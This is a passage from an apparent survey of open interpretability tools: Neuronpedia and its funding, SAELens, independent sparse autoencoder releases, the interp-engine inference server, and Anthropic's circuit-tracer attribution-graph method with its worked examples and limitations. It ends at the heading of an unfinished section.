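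Other outsiders have done the same on a small scale. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka SAE with about 131,000 latents for one layer of the 31B model. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, from an individual's Hugging Face account, aims to provide a 49,152-latent SAE for the residual stream at every layer of a much smaller model, and publishes each layer as it is finished. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trains SAEs with 6,144 latents on one layer of the same small model, using only the activations for images.

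## Neuronpedia and SAELens: a nonprofit that hosts everyone's results

Neuronpedia is a free website that gives people labels for the latents of SAEs from companies, universities and individuals, and a place to look the latents up. Decode Research, a small nonprofit project, runs the site and also develops SAELens, the library that Google recommends for loading Gemma Scope.

### From a guessing game to a research platform

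Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he started with OpenAI's neuron data and code and added data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of texts that strongly activate individual neurons. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations, advised him informally.

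The first version of Neuronpedia was a role-playing game with pixel art, a leaderboard and an item shop. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron and guessed what they had in common, and OpenAI's scoring code graded the guesses. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, though most of GPT-4's had scored poorly. Lin hoped to use the players' answers to train a model that could explain neurons accurately.

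Around the start of 2024 Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher in the MATS training programme, published SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and he and Lin put all of their roughly 295,000 latents on the site. Lin then closed the game on Bloom's advice. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) describes Lin as working full time on engineering and design, with Bloom now helping to set the direction. It compares the plan to the shared databases of genes and proteins that biologists use, and predicts that some of the site's tools will be useful only until researchers have settled a particular question.

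In March 2025, after delaying most new features for two months, Lin released Neuronpedia's code and data. The data totaled over 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with more than 60 million latents, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. Anyone can now run a private copy or add features to the public site. Lin did this mainly because every new research collaboration took up his team's time, and outside researchers could write some of the code for these collaborations themselves.

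By October 2026 the site listed about 40 models. It also covers much more than SAEs, which is useful given the doubts about them. Neuronpedia's documentation lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, along with tools for steering and drawing attribution graphs.

### One latent, from upload to page

Latent 6548 belongs to a Gemma Scope SAE for the layer 16 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE has 16,384 latents, about 78 of which are active on a typical token.

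The project's README, copied in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, explains how a new SAE gets onto the site:

1. The maker uploads the weights to Hugging Face.
2. The maker adds an entry to SAELens's registry, giving the model, the location of the files, the hook point and the page address that the SAE should have on Neuronpedia.
3. A program called SAEDashboard runs the model and the SAE on sample text and collects the data for each latent's page. The README's example uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, which takes between half an hour and a few hours.
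4. The maker converts the output with a script and emails Neuronpedia, whose staff put it in the public store.

The amount of sample text limits how many examples Neuronpedia can show for a rare latent. For the matching SAE at layer 14, Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. That text would contain only about five examples of a latent that is active on one token in a million. For the largest Gemma 3 model, Neuronpedia used 392,802 passages of 256 tokens, or about 100 million tokens, which would contain about a hundred examples.

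Each page shows the passages on which the latent is most active, and the tokens whose scores its direction raises or lowers most. A language model then reads this evidence and writes a label. Neuronpedia's page for latent 6548 has three labels, made with two methods and three different models:

| Label | Labelling model |
|---|---|
| references to density in various contexts | GPT-4o mini |
| "density" | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
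| density of things | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

The labels name the same subject but don't show whether the latent responds to the word or the idea. The first label comes from OpenAI's method. Neuronpedia wrote another method, modelled on one that Anthropic used for attribution graphs. It shows the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak of activity, the token at the peak, and the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most.

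Neuronpedia's server uses Delphi, EleutherAI's open library, to write and score labels for latents. A good label should let another model tell the passages that activate a latent from those that don't. EleutherAI found that open-weight models do this job reasonably well, though somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have cost over six times as much.

A score can't replace a direct test, because the passages that activate a latent most may misrepresent what else it does. Neuronpedia therefore lets users type their own text and see which tokens activate the latent. For latent 6548, a researcher could try a sentence about a tightly packed crowd that never uses the word "density". If the latent doesn't activate, the second label is probably the best of the three.

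Users can search for latents whose labels resemble a phrase, or enter a text and see which latents are most active on it. They can also steer a model with a latent's direction or one of their own. An example in Neuronpedia's Python library uploads a "dinosaurs" vector, adds it at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a strength of 44, and prompts the model for a one-sentence story. The site returns the reply with a link that the researcher can share. Almost everything on the site is also available through an API, so programs can send these requests automatically.

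### SAELens and the registry

SAELens contains code for training SAEs before they reach the site, including several designs that came out of companies, such as Anthropic's version of JumpReLU. Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin wrote it, and Chanin does most of the current development. In April 2026 Neuronpedia announced an addition called SynthSAEBench, a test with about 16,000 artificial features. Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a real model, but researchers created these features themselves, so they can check whether an SAE finds them.

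For most users, the loading code is more important. Groups that train SAEs tend to store them in different formats. SAELens converts the files to one standard format, and a researcher can load an SAE by giving two names. According to Decode Research's *SAELens*, the names for one of DeepMind's SAEs are `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` for the collection and `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` for the SAE within it. The names come from the registry, a public list of released SAEs. If the files are in an unfamiliar format, somebody has to write a converter, and Decode Research invites people to contribute theirs.

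SAELens also loads files from frontier developers. Decode Research's *Usage Guide* has working examples for both Gemma Scope collections, and a change log at Safety CLI records the addition of OpenAI's TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small. Those SAEs therefore stayed easy to load after OpenAI stopped updating its own code.

The loaded SAE accepts activations from TransformerLens, NNsight or Hugging Face's own software. Most SAEs were trained on a model's raw activations, but TransformerLens's older loader changes some of these by default. The guide warns that this may break the SAE and recommends loading the model without that processing. A researcher who missed the warning might wrongly conclude that the SAE was faulty.

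SAELens also deals with the error that every SAE makes. In the toy example from the introduction, an SAE turned the activation (3, 4) into (2.7, 3.6) with a single active latent. Suppose a researcher wants to know what that latent does and sets it to zero. If the later layers simply receive the SAE's output, the result mixes the effect of removing the latent with the effect of the SAE's mistakes. SAELens can add the original error back:

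$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction after the researcher's change. With the latent at zero, the model receives only the error, (0.3, 0.4). This differs from the original by exactly the latent's contribution, (2.7, 3.6). If the researcher changes nothing, the model receives (3, 4) and behaves normally. The drawback is that when the SAE has partly missed a concept, some of it may remain in the error after its latent is switched off.

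### Independent makers of SAEs

Google's SAEs only fit Google's models, so much of the research on Llama, Qwen and other model families depends on SAEs trained by others. Independent groups have trained many of these.

EleutherAI supplied an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that uses a variant of OpenAI's TopK design. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai made Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for the same model, and later made another set for a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Neuronpedia also lists OpenMOSS's work on attribution graphs that cover attention as well as the MLP layers.

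Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, covered a much larger model in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025. The announcement describes one SAE for each model, at layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model. On average, 121 latents are active at once in the 70B model's SAE and 91 in the 8B model's. Goodfire started from a recipe that Anthropic had published.

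The SAEs also powered Ember, Goodfire's paid API. In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to an earlier post, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Neuronpedia had already added the 70B SAE in November 2025, with labels and live use of the model, its largest at the time. People who had relied on Goodfire's service for this SAE could switch to Neuronpedia's free one, which would have been much harder if Goodfire had not released the weights.

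Individuals have supplied many SAEs. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* presents Chanin's SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and the 1B version of Gemma 3, all of which load through SAELens. He has since released others for Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and the nonprofit Ai2's Olmo 3. Adam Karvonen trained SAEs for Qwen3 and, with Can Rager, contributed SAE Bench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. Andy Arditi's SAEs for gpt-oss are also available.

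These people often chose the models researchers were asking for, and they could move quickly because each release was small. Decode Research hosts SAEs and also trains some itself, including a set for Qwen 3.5.

### interp-engine

Running a model costs far more than hosting a page about it, because every live test or steering request needs a GPU with the model in memory. Neuronpedia has repeatedly changed the software it uses to serve these requests. Its older servers used TransformerLens's model names. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that NNsight now ran several models, including Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B. Seven months later, Lin (2026) announced the site's own replacement in *Introducing: interp-engine*.

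Research libraries are easy to hook into but slow. Commercial services run models on inference servers, programs that get as much work as possible out of each GPU, partly by handling many users' requests together. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), which presents IBM's plug-in for the popular open-source server vLLM, explains that turning off programmable features makes a model much cheaper to run. Access to activations is often one of the features turned off.

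The slow route becomes hopeless for large jobs. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* considers collecting activations on 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, this takes

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{100} = 3 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds} \approx 347\ \text{days}$$

At forty times that speed, it would take about nine days. Goodfire's engineers wanted tens of thousands of tokens per second, so they modified SGLang, another inference server.

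Interp-engine uses vLLM by default and adds ways to read and change activations while the model generates text. Lin writes that standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. Interp-engine has 34 hook points with the same names in every architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, and handles newer models with several parallel residual streams. For example, a researcher can request the attention output in two different models without learning how each one stores it. A companion tool works out which GPU a model needs for the chosen hook points and text length.

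Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. In a side-by-side demonstration that applied a Jacobian lens to the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster. The first figure may be so much higher because throughput normally counts the tokens from all requests running at once. Both comparisons are with software that was never built to serve many users, and a good part of the gain must come from vLLM.

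Comparing interp-engine with rival tools that also use vLLM would be a harder test. *vLLM-Lens* reports running three lie-detection probes on 371 samples in under four and a half minutes with Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model spread over four machines. The tool works only on the residual stream, though, so it can't do everything interp-engine can.

Lin's team also checked the numbers for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability engines. The team found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped to fix them. Lin doesn't say which engines or what the errors were, so it is hard to tell whether any published research needs correcting. The comparison scripts are public, and the team plans to keep running them. These comparisons may be the most valuable part of the release, because a bug in one library is very hard to notice without running the same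 prompt through another.

### Who pays

Neuronpedia had little funding in its first months. *Regranting in 2026* describes a $2,500 grant in July 2023 as its first funding, and a $25,000 grant that same month that funded six months of Bloom's research. Both came through Manifund, the crowdfunding site that later helped TransformerLens. Austin Chen, who made the $2,500 grant, estimated that the work Lin had already done would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Lin also mentioned a separate grant, apparently of $25,000.

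This money ran out on 9 February 2024, and Lin began to pay the bills himself. On his Manifund funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers*, he asked for $250,000 to keep the site going for a year, including about $90,000 for taxes. He budgeted $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers, $3,000 for contractors, and $5,000 to $7,000 for his living costs. He was working more than 70 hours a week and writing all of the code. The Long Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports work on risks from AI, then funded the site for a year, though neither Lin nor the 2024 announcement gives the amount.

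That budget was about four times the cost of a year of Bryce Meyer's work on TransformerLens and about a ninth of NDIF's annual spending. It must be out of date, because in early 2024 the site hosted only GPT-2 small, which can more or less run without a GPU, and it now serves a model with 70 billion parameters.

The Neuronpedia front page now lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, AISTOF (a fund for AI safety projects), Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, without amounts. Decode Research is the site's own organization, so its name doesn't show where the money originally came from. *Decode*, a donation page, lists Decode Research's legal home as Ashgro Inc, a nonprofit that hosts other people's projects. The page also lists Chanin, who already trains SAEs for Neuronpedia, as a donor to the site.

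Decode Research applied on Manifund for a separate grant (*Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*) to cover the computing needed to make 40 million pages and labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs. At EleutherAI's estimated price for an open-weight model, the labels alone would have cost about $35,000. Neel Nanda, whose DeepMind team had made the SAEs, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. The application gave few details at first. When Chen, an outside funder, asked for more, Lin explained that he had worried about revealing something DeepMind wanted to keep private. The project was already public, so he added the details, and the omission did no harm.

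Anthropic's role is more recent. Lin didn't name the company among his supporters in March 2025. The first joint project followed in June, according to the list of posts in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, and several more came in 2026. Anthropic now funds the site and is a major supplier of the methods on it. Most of the tools at the top of the front page come from Anthropic researchers or fellows.

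The arrangement benefits both sides. Outsiders can use Anthropic's methods only on open-weight models, and somebody has to host those models and build a page that people can use. Neuronpedia does this work, so Anthropic doesn't have to run a public service. In return, Neuronpedia gets money and new research to show, and its users can try a method soon after publication.

Neuronpedia still has a conflict of interest. Its engineering time is scarce, and a company that helps pay for it may find it easier to get its projects built and featured. A place at the top of the page is therefore not independent evidence that a method works. So far there is little sign that funding decides what gets in. The site hosts material from Anthropic's competitors, and it added AxBench, the Stanford study in which SAEs did badly at steering. Its code and data are also under an open licence, so a rival could copy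 the whole site, but would have to find GPUs to run it.

A bigger worry might be that Anthropic could lose interest, since its interpretability team has already moved away from much of the older research that Neuronpedia hosts. The size of Anthropic's funding isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the site would lose a small or large part of its budget.

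## Circuit-tracer: an Anthropic method built into a shared library

Neuronpedia's first joint project with Anthropic was circuit-tracer, a library for drawing attribution graphs. These graphs show which latents and input tokens contributed to a model's output on one prompt, and by how much. Anthropic's researchers published the method in March 2025 and used it on Claude. The library, released on 29 May, applies the method to models that anyone can download. Two Anthropic fellows wrote the library, and Decode Research put it on the web. Google DeepMind had trained the first transcoders it used for Gemma.

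### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of a model's MLP layers at once. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The imitation of layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over the latents of all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

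Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of latent activations at layer $\ell'$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs, because models often repeat the same signal in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model really does pass the signal along step by step, the shorter graph leaves those steps out.

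Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for a small 18-layer research model. When the small model's largest transcoder replaced its MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original model that often is a poor basis for explaining it.

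They therefore correct the stand-in separately for each prompt by adding, at every layer and position, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. With the corrections, the stand-in's output matches the model's exactly, but only on that prompt.

### Direct effects

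The next step is to hold fixed the attention patterns, meaning how much each head draws on each earlier position. The researchers copy the patterns from the real run, along with the scaling factors used in normalization, and treat them all as constants. Between one latent and the next, only multiplication and addition are then left, so the direct effect of a source latent $s$ on a target $t$ has an exact value:

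$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

The source has activation $a_s$ and writes the vector $d_{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. The target reads with its encoder vector $e_t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes the path from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. The sum runs over the layers where the source writes before the target reads.

Suppose a "Texas" latent at the word "Dallas" has an activation of 5. It writes (0.2, 0.1) at one layer and (0.1, 0) at the next, or (0.3, 0.1) in total. An attention head at the last position gives "Dallas" 40% of its attention and passes the vector on otherwise unchanged. A "say Austin" latent there has the encoder vector (2, 4). The direct effect is

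$$5 \times 0.4 \times (0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4) = 2$$

If attention could vary, a stronger Texas latent might also change the 40%, and the effect would no longer be a simple product. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the core of this calculation for ordinary transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues extended it to cross-layer transcoders.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program has to find the ones that matter. It takes the size of each effect entering a node, ignores the sign, and scales the effects so that they add up to 1. The graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" might then look like this, with invented numbers:

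| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| "Austin" as the next word | 60% "say Austin" latent, 20% "Dallas" directly, 20% error nodes |
| "say Austin" latent | 50% "Texas" latent, 30% "capital", 20% error nodes |
| "Texas" latent | 90% "Dallas", 10% error nodes |

To get a node's influence on the answer, the program multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths. The Texas latent has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. "Dallas" has 0.20 directly and 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 by way of Texas, so 0.47 in all. If $N$ is the matrix of shares, a single formula covers paths of every length:

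$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then prunes the connections in a similar way. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one connection in 500. On one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236. A researcher then has to read the remaining graph, label the latents and group those that do the same job, mostly by hand.

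### Swapping Texas for California

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might work out the state first or might have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, and its output would be the same either way. In a companion paper, Anthropic found Texas latents between Dallas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests the two-step route. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer* and also found Texas latents.

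A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by intervening. They drew a second graph for the same question, asked about Oakland instead, and found a group of California latents. Then they reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas latents' activations multiplied by −4 and the California latents set to ten times their original values. On a reworded version of the prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. "Sacramento", which had not been among the five most likely words, became the most likely at 30%.

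This is good evidence that Gemma represents the state and uses it, but weaker evidence that the graph's details are right, because the changes were so large. Ameisen and colleagues often needed changes this large too, and suspect that their latents capture only part of each mechanism. They also point out that a graph's direct effects will nearly always pass this kind of test, since the same fixed weights determine both the prediction and the result. The indirect effects are the real test. If latent A excites B and B excites C, weakening A should also weaken C.

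For a broader check, they removed every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later latents. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

### What Anthropic released

In March 2025, Anthropic released the paper, with pseudocode for the pruning, and a simplified version of its internal viewer under a permissive licence, but no code for computing the graphs. Hanna and colleagues report that no public implementation existed when they started circuit-tracer. The library provided one and also let researchers view and label graphs and run interventions, so they no longer had to combine several tools.

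Anthropic kept its transcoders for Claude private. They would have been of little use anyway to people without access to Claude's activations, just as OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 is of little use without access to GPT-4's. Neuronpedia displays the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from Anthropic's paper (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*), and outsiders can explore these but can't generate new ones for Claude.

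Circuit-tracer doesn't train transcoders, which is the step that takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents, the estimate was 3,844 hours, or 20 days on a server with eight H100s. Independent groups have since written their own training code, including *CLT-Forge* (2026). CLT-Forge's funders include the German research ministry and several charitable organizations, such as Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

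### Who supplied each part

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in the company's fellowship programme. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two of the lead researchers on the original method, mentored them.

| Part | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Method | Anthropic staff, building on Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda |
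| Library | Hanna and Piotrowski, as Anthropic fellows |
| First transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | Google DeepMind, from Gemma Scope |
| Transcoders for Llama and Qwen, and cross-layer ones for Gemma 2 2B | Hanna, Piotrowski and their mentors |
| Graph viewer | Anthropic |
| Neuronpedia version and hosting | Decode Research |
| Access to activations | TransformerLens, later also NNsight |

The library paper lists Hanna's affiliation as the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski's as Anthropic. It acknowledges the fellowship programme's support for the project, so Anthropic probably paid for most of the computing. Anthropic did not have to pay for everything, because Gemma Scope's transcoders already existed and the default version of the library inherits its hooks from the TransformerLens class, which volunteers had maintained for years.

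Decode Research made the method much easier to try by letting visitors to Neuronpedia type a prompt and get a graph with a label for each latent. By mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the launch, users had made almost 5,000 graphs. Decode Research also wrote a new labelling method, because the old one often missed latents that predict the next word. The old method had labelled one such latent "citation numbers", even though the number 8 followed each of its strongest activations. The new method labels it "say 8".

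### Memory and speed

Cross-layer transcoders can be far larger than the models they imitate. Hanna and Piotrowski, in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, list one for Gemma 2 2B with about 98,000 latents per layer. As with Gemma 3 1B, that means 351 decoder vectors for each latent per layer, here with 2,304 entries each:

$$98{,}000 \times 351 \times 2{,}304 \approx 79\ \text{billion}$$

That is about 30 times the model's parameter count, more than any ordinary GPU could hold. Only a small fraction of the latents are active on any prompt, so circuit-tracer leaves the decoders on disk and loads what it needs. This keeps GPU memory use to about that of the model alone.

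Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. A free online notebook from Google can provide the 15 GB. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had only covered models of up to 2 billion.

Drawing a graph takes one backward pass through the model for each latent whose inputs the program traces, and longer prompts activate more latents. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced only the 7,500 most influential latents. Lin reports that Neuronpedia took a few seconds per graph at first, when it drew them only for Gemma 2 2B. Larger models take longer because each backward pass requires more computation, but extra GPU memory speeds up the work.

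### Five organizations compare results

In August 2025, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review of the method (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025). They concluded that the replications reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings. Several of them had developed the method or the library, so the most independent evidence comes from EleutherAI and Goodfire, which had each written their own code.

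The graphs for Gemma 2 2B included both the step through Texas and shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently uses both. In Llama 3.2 1B, the graphs showed latents that track where a clause ends. The model uses them on ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Intervening on these latents changed how the model continued the sentence.

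Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some latents responded only to starting years close to 11, lowering the scores of smaller numbers and raising those of larger ones. Others raised the scores of large numbers whatever the starting year. One latent raised the scores of even numbers after an odd starting year, which doesn't help with the task. Earlier research using other methods had found less specialized parts in the same computation. The reviewers attribute the difference to the way sparse transcoders represent computation, so some of this detail may come from the tool and not from GPT-2.

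The review also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs than single-layer ones, though not dramatically so, even with the same number of parameters. Skip connections, which DeepMind later recommended for tracing circuits, reduced reconstruction error in both models but improved the graphs only in Llama.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

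The review's main measure is the replacement score, which is the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the answer without passing through an error node. In the invented Dallas graph, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.47 and "capital" has 0.18, so the score is 0.65. The other 0.35 begins at error nodes.

On GPT-2, one of the reviewers' better transcoders scored 0.723, so more than a quarter of the influence came from parts nobody could interpret. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and single-layer ones scored 0.37. These scores are for full graphs, and pruning lowers them.

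A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. The reviewers trained the GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's predictions more closely without error nodes. The match improved, but the score fell to 0.705. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts, and the one with the worst reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score. It also had the most active latents, 452 per token, which created more paths for influence to bypass the error nodes. The paper's own design, which sets one total for active latents across all layers, scored only 0.04 higher than a version that fixes the number for each layer.

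Error nodes can also be concentrated where they most hinder the analysis. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request.

The replacement score also leaves out a large part of the model, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should predict "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to 1945, but did not show how the model determined that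 1945 was right. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude has "can't answer" latents that familiar names switch off. To find out why the model invents facts about somebody, a researcher has to know why those latents were off, and may need to compare the prompt with one about an unknown person.

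Lindsey and colleagues add that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This may be partly because each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how the model adds numbers in general.

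It is also unclear whether the method needs transcoders. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed the model's own neurons with weak activations removed. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", and that replacements built from neurons kept a model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did. The rest of the method would work with neurons too, and Hanna and colleagues had planned to add them to the library. If neurons are good enough, tracing a new model would no longer require hundreds of GPU hours to train transcoders first.

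### OpenMOSS adds attention

Anthropic's researchers had tried training a wide attention layer with many heads to imitate the model's own, according to an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread. OpenMOSS, the team behind Llama Scope, developed a related method that outsiders can now use, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with components that each ideally do one understandable thing, much as a transcoder does for an MLP layer. Together, Lorsa and transcoders cover both halves of every layer.

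Lorsa shows what information moves between positions. To explain why the model looked at a particular position, OpenMOSS also traces the attention score. Before normalization, a head's score depends on the vector $x$ at the position doing the looking and the vector $y$ at the position it looks at. If each vector is a sum of latents, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $c_j$, the score splits into pairs:

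$$x^{\top} W y = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \left(d_i^{\top} W c_j\right)$$

In the Aunt Sally example, the important pair would probably be a latent for "this word is Aunt" at the end of the prompt and one for "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". A hundred active latents at each position give 10,000 pairs, so the tool lists only the top contributors.

Neuronpedia added these graphs in April 2026 for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the Dallas prompt as an example (Lin and colleagues describe the release). The graphs address what may be the method's biggest gap, but someone must train a second set of components for any other model before users can make them for it.

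### More models, and a new home

Version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, released around the time of the joint review, added cross-layer transcoders. At first the library could only handle models that TransformerLens supported. Version 0.3.1 let it use NNsight instead, so it now works with any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if someone has transcoders for the model and writes a short mapping. Chanin and colleagues credit this version to Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of NDIF and David Chanin of Decode Research.

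The change made Gemma 3 available, using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* lists support for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It describes the NNsight version as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. Hanna and colleagues had planned to let users run it on NDIF's public servers instead of their own GPUs.

In 2026, Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for Top-K transcoders that Zhao and other researchers at Meta had trained. These probably come from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). Other groups have used the method with transcoders they trained themselves. For *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers trained transcoders for Gemma 3 4B to study how it handles images and text together.

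Neuronpedia's staff still describe circuit-tracer as Anthropic's library, but people at other organizations did much of the later work. The code has also moved from the safety-research GitHub account, listed in the 2025 library paper, to Decode Research's account, listed in the citation on PyPI. Anyone who installs circuit-tracer with Python's standard installer may get a different version, because an individual developer published version 0.5.0 of the PyPI package from a personal copy of the code.

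## Anthropic's 2026 research code: published but not maintained

Circuit-tracer kept gaining features because people outside Anthropic could change the code. In 2026 Anthropic released code for three more interpretability methods: HeadVis on 4 May, natural language autoencoders on 7 May and the Jacobian lens on 6 July. Anthropic says on the front pages of the HeadVis and Jacobian lens repositories that it doesn't maintain the code and won't accept contributions.

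### HeadVis

An attention head is harder to study than a neuron because it works on pairs of tokens. A head that researchers know from one task often does other things too, so *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer that shows what a head does across ordinary text.

HeadVis first shows the user a plot of every attention head in the model, arranged by measures such as how often the head attends back to repeated text. The user chooses a head, reads the passages where it is most active, and points at a token to see where the head attends from there. For any pair of tokens, HeadVis can also split the attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, much as OpenMOSS's graphs do.

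One attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku matched rhymes. At the word "gleam" in a poem, it attended to the line break after "dream". The main pair of latents represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, so it had learned where a line ends in a rhyming poem.

Another head attends between places. To test a guess about it, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. But many of the passages where this head is most active don't fit the pattern. In one, about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An earlier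 head had copied information about Zambia to the "a", which the text alone doesn't show.

### A skeleton for a coding agent

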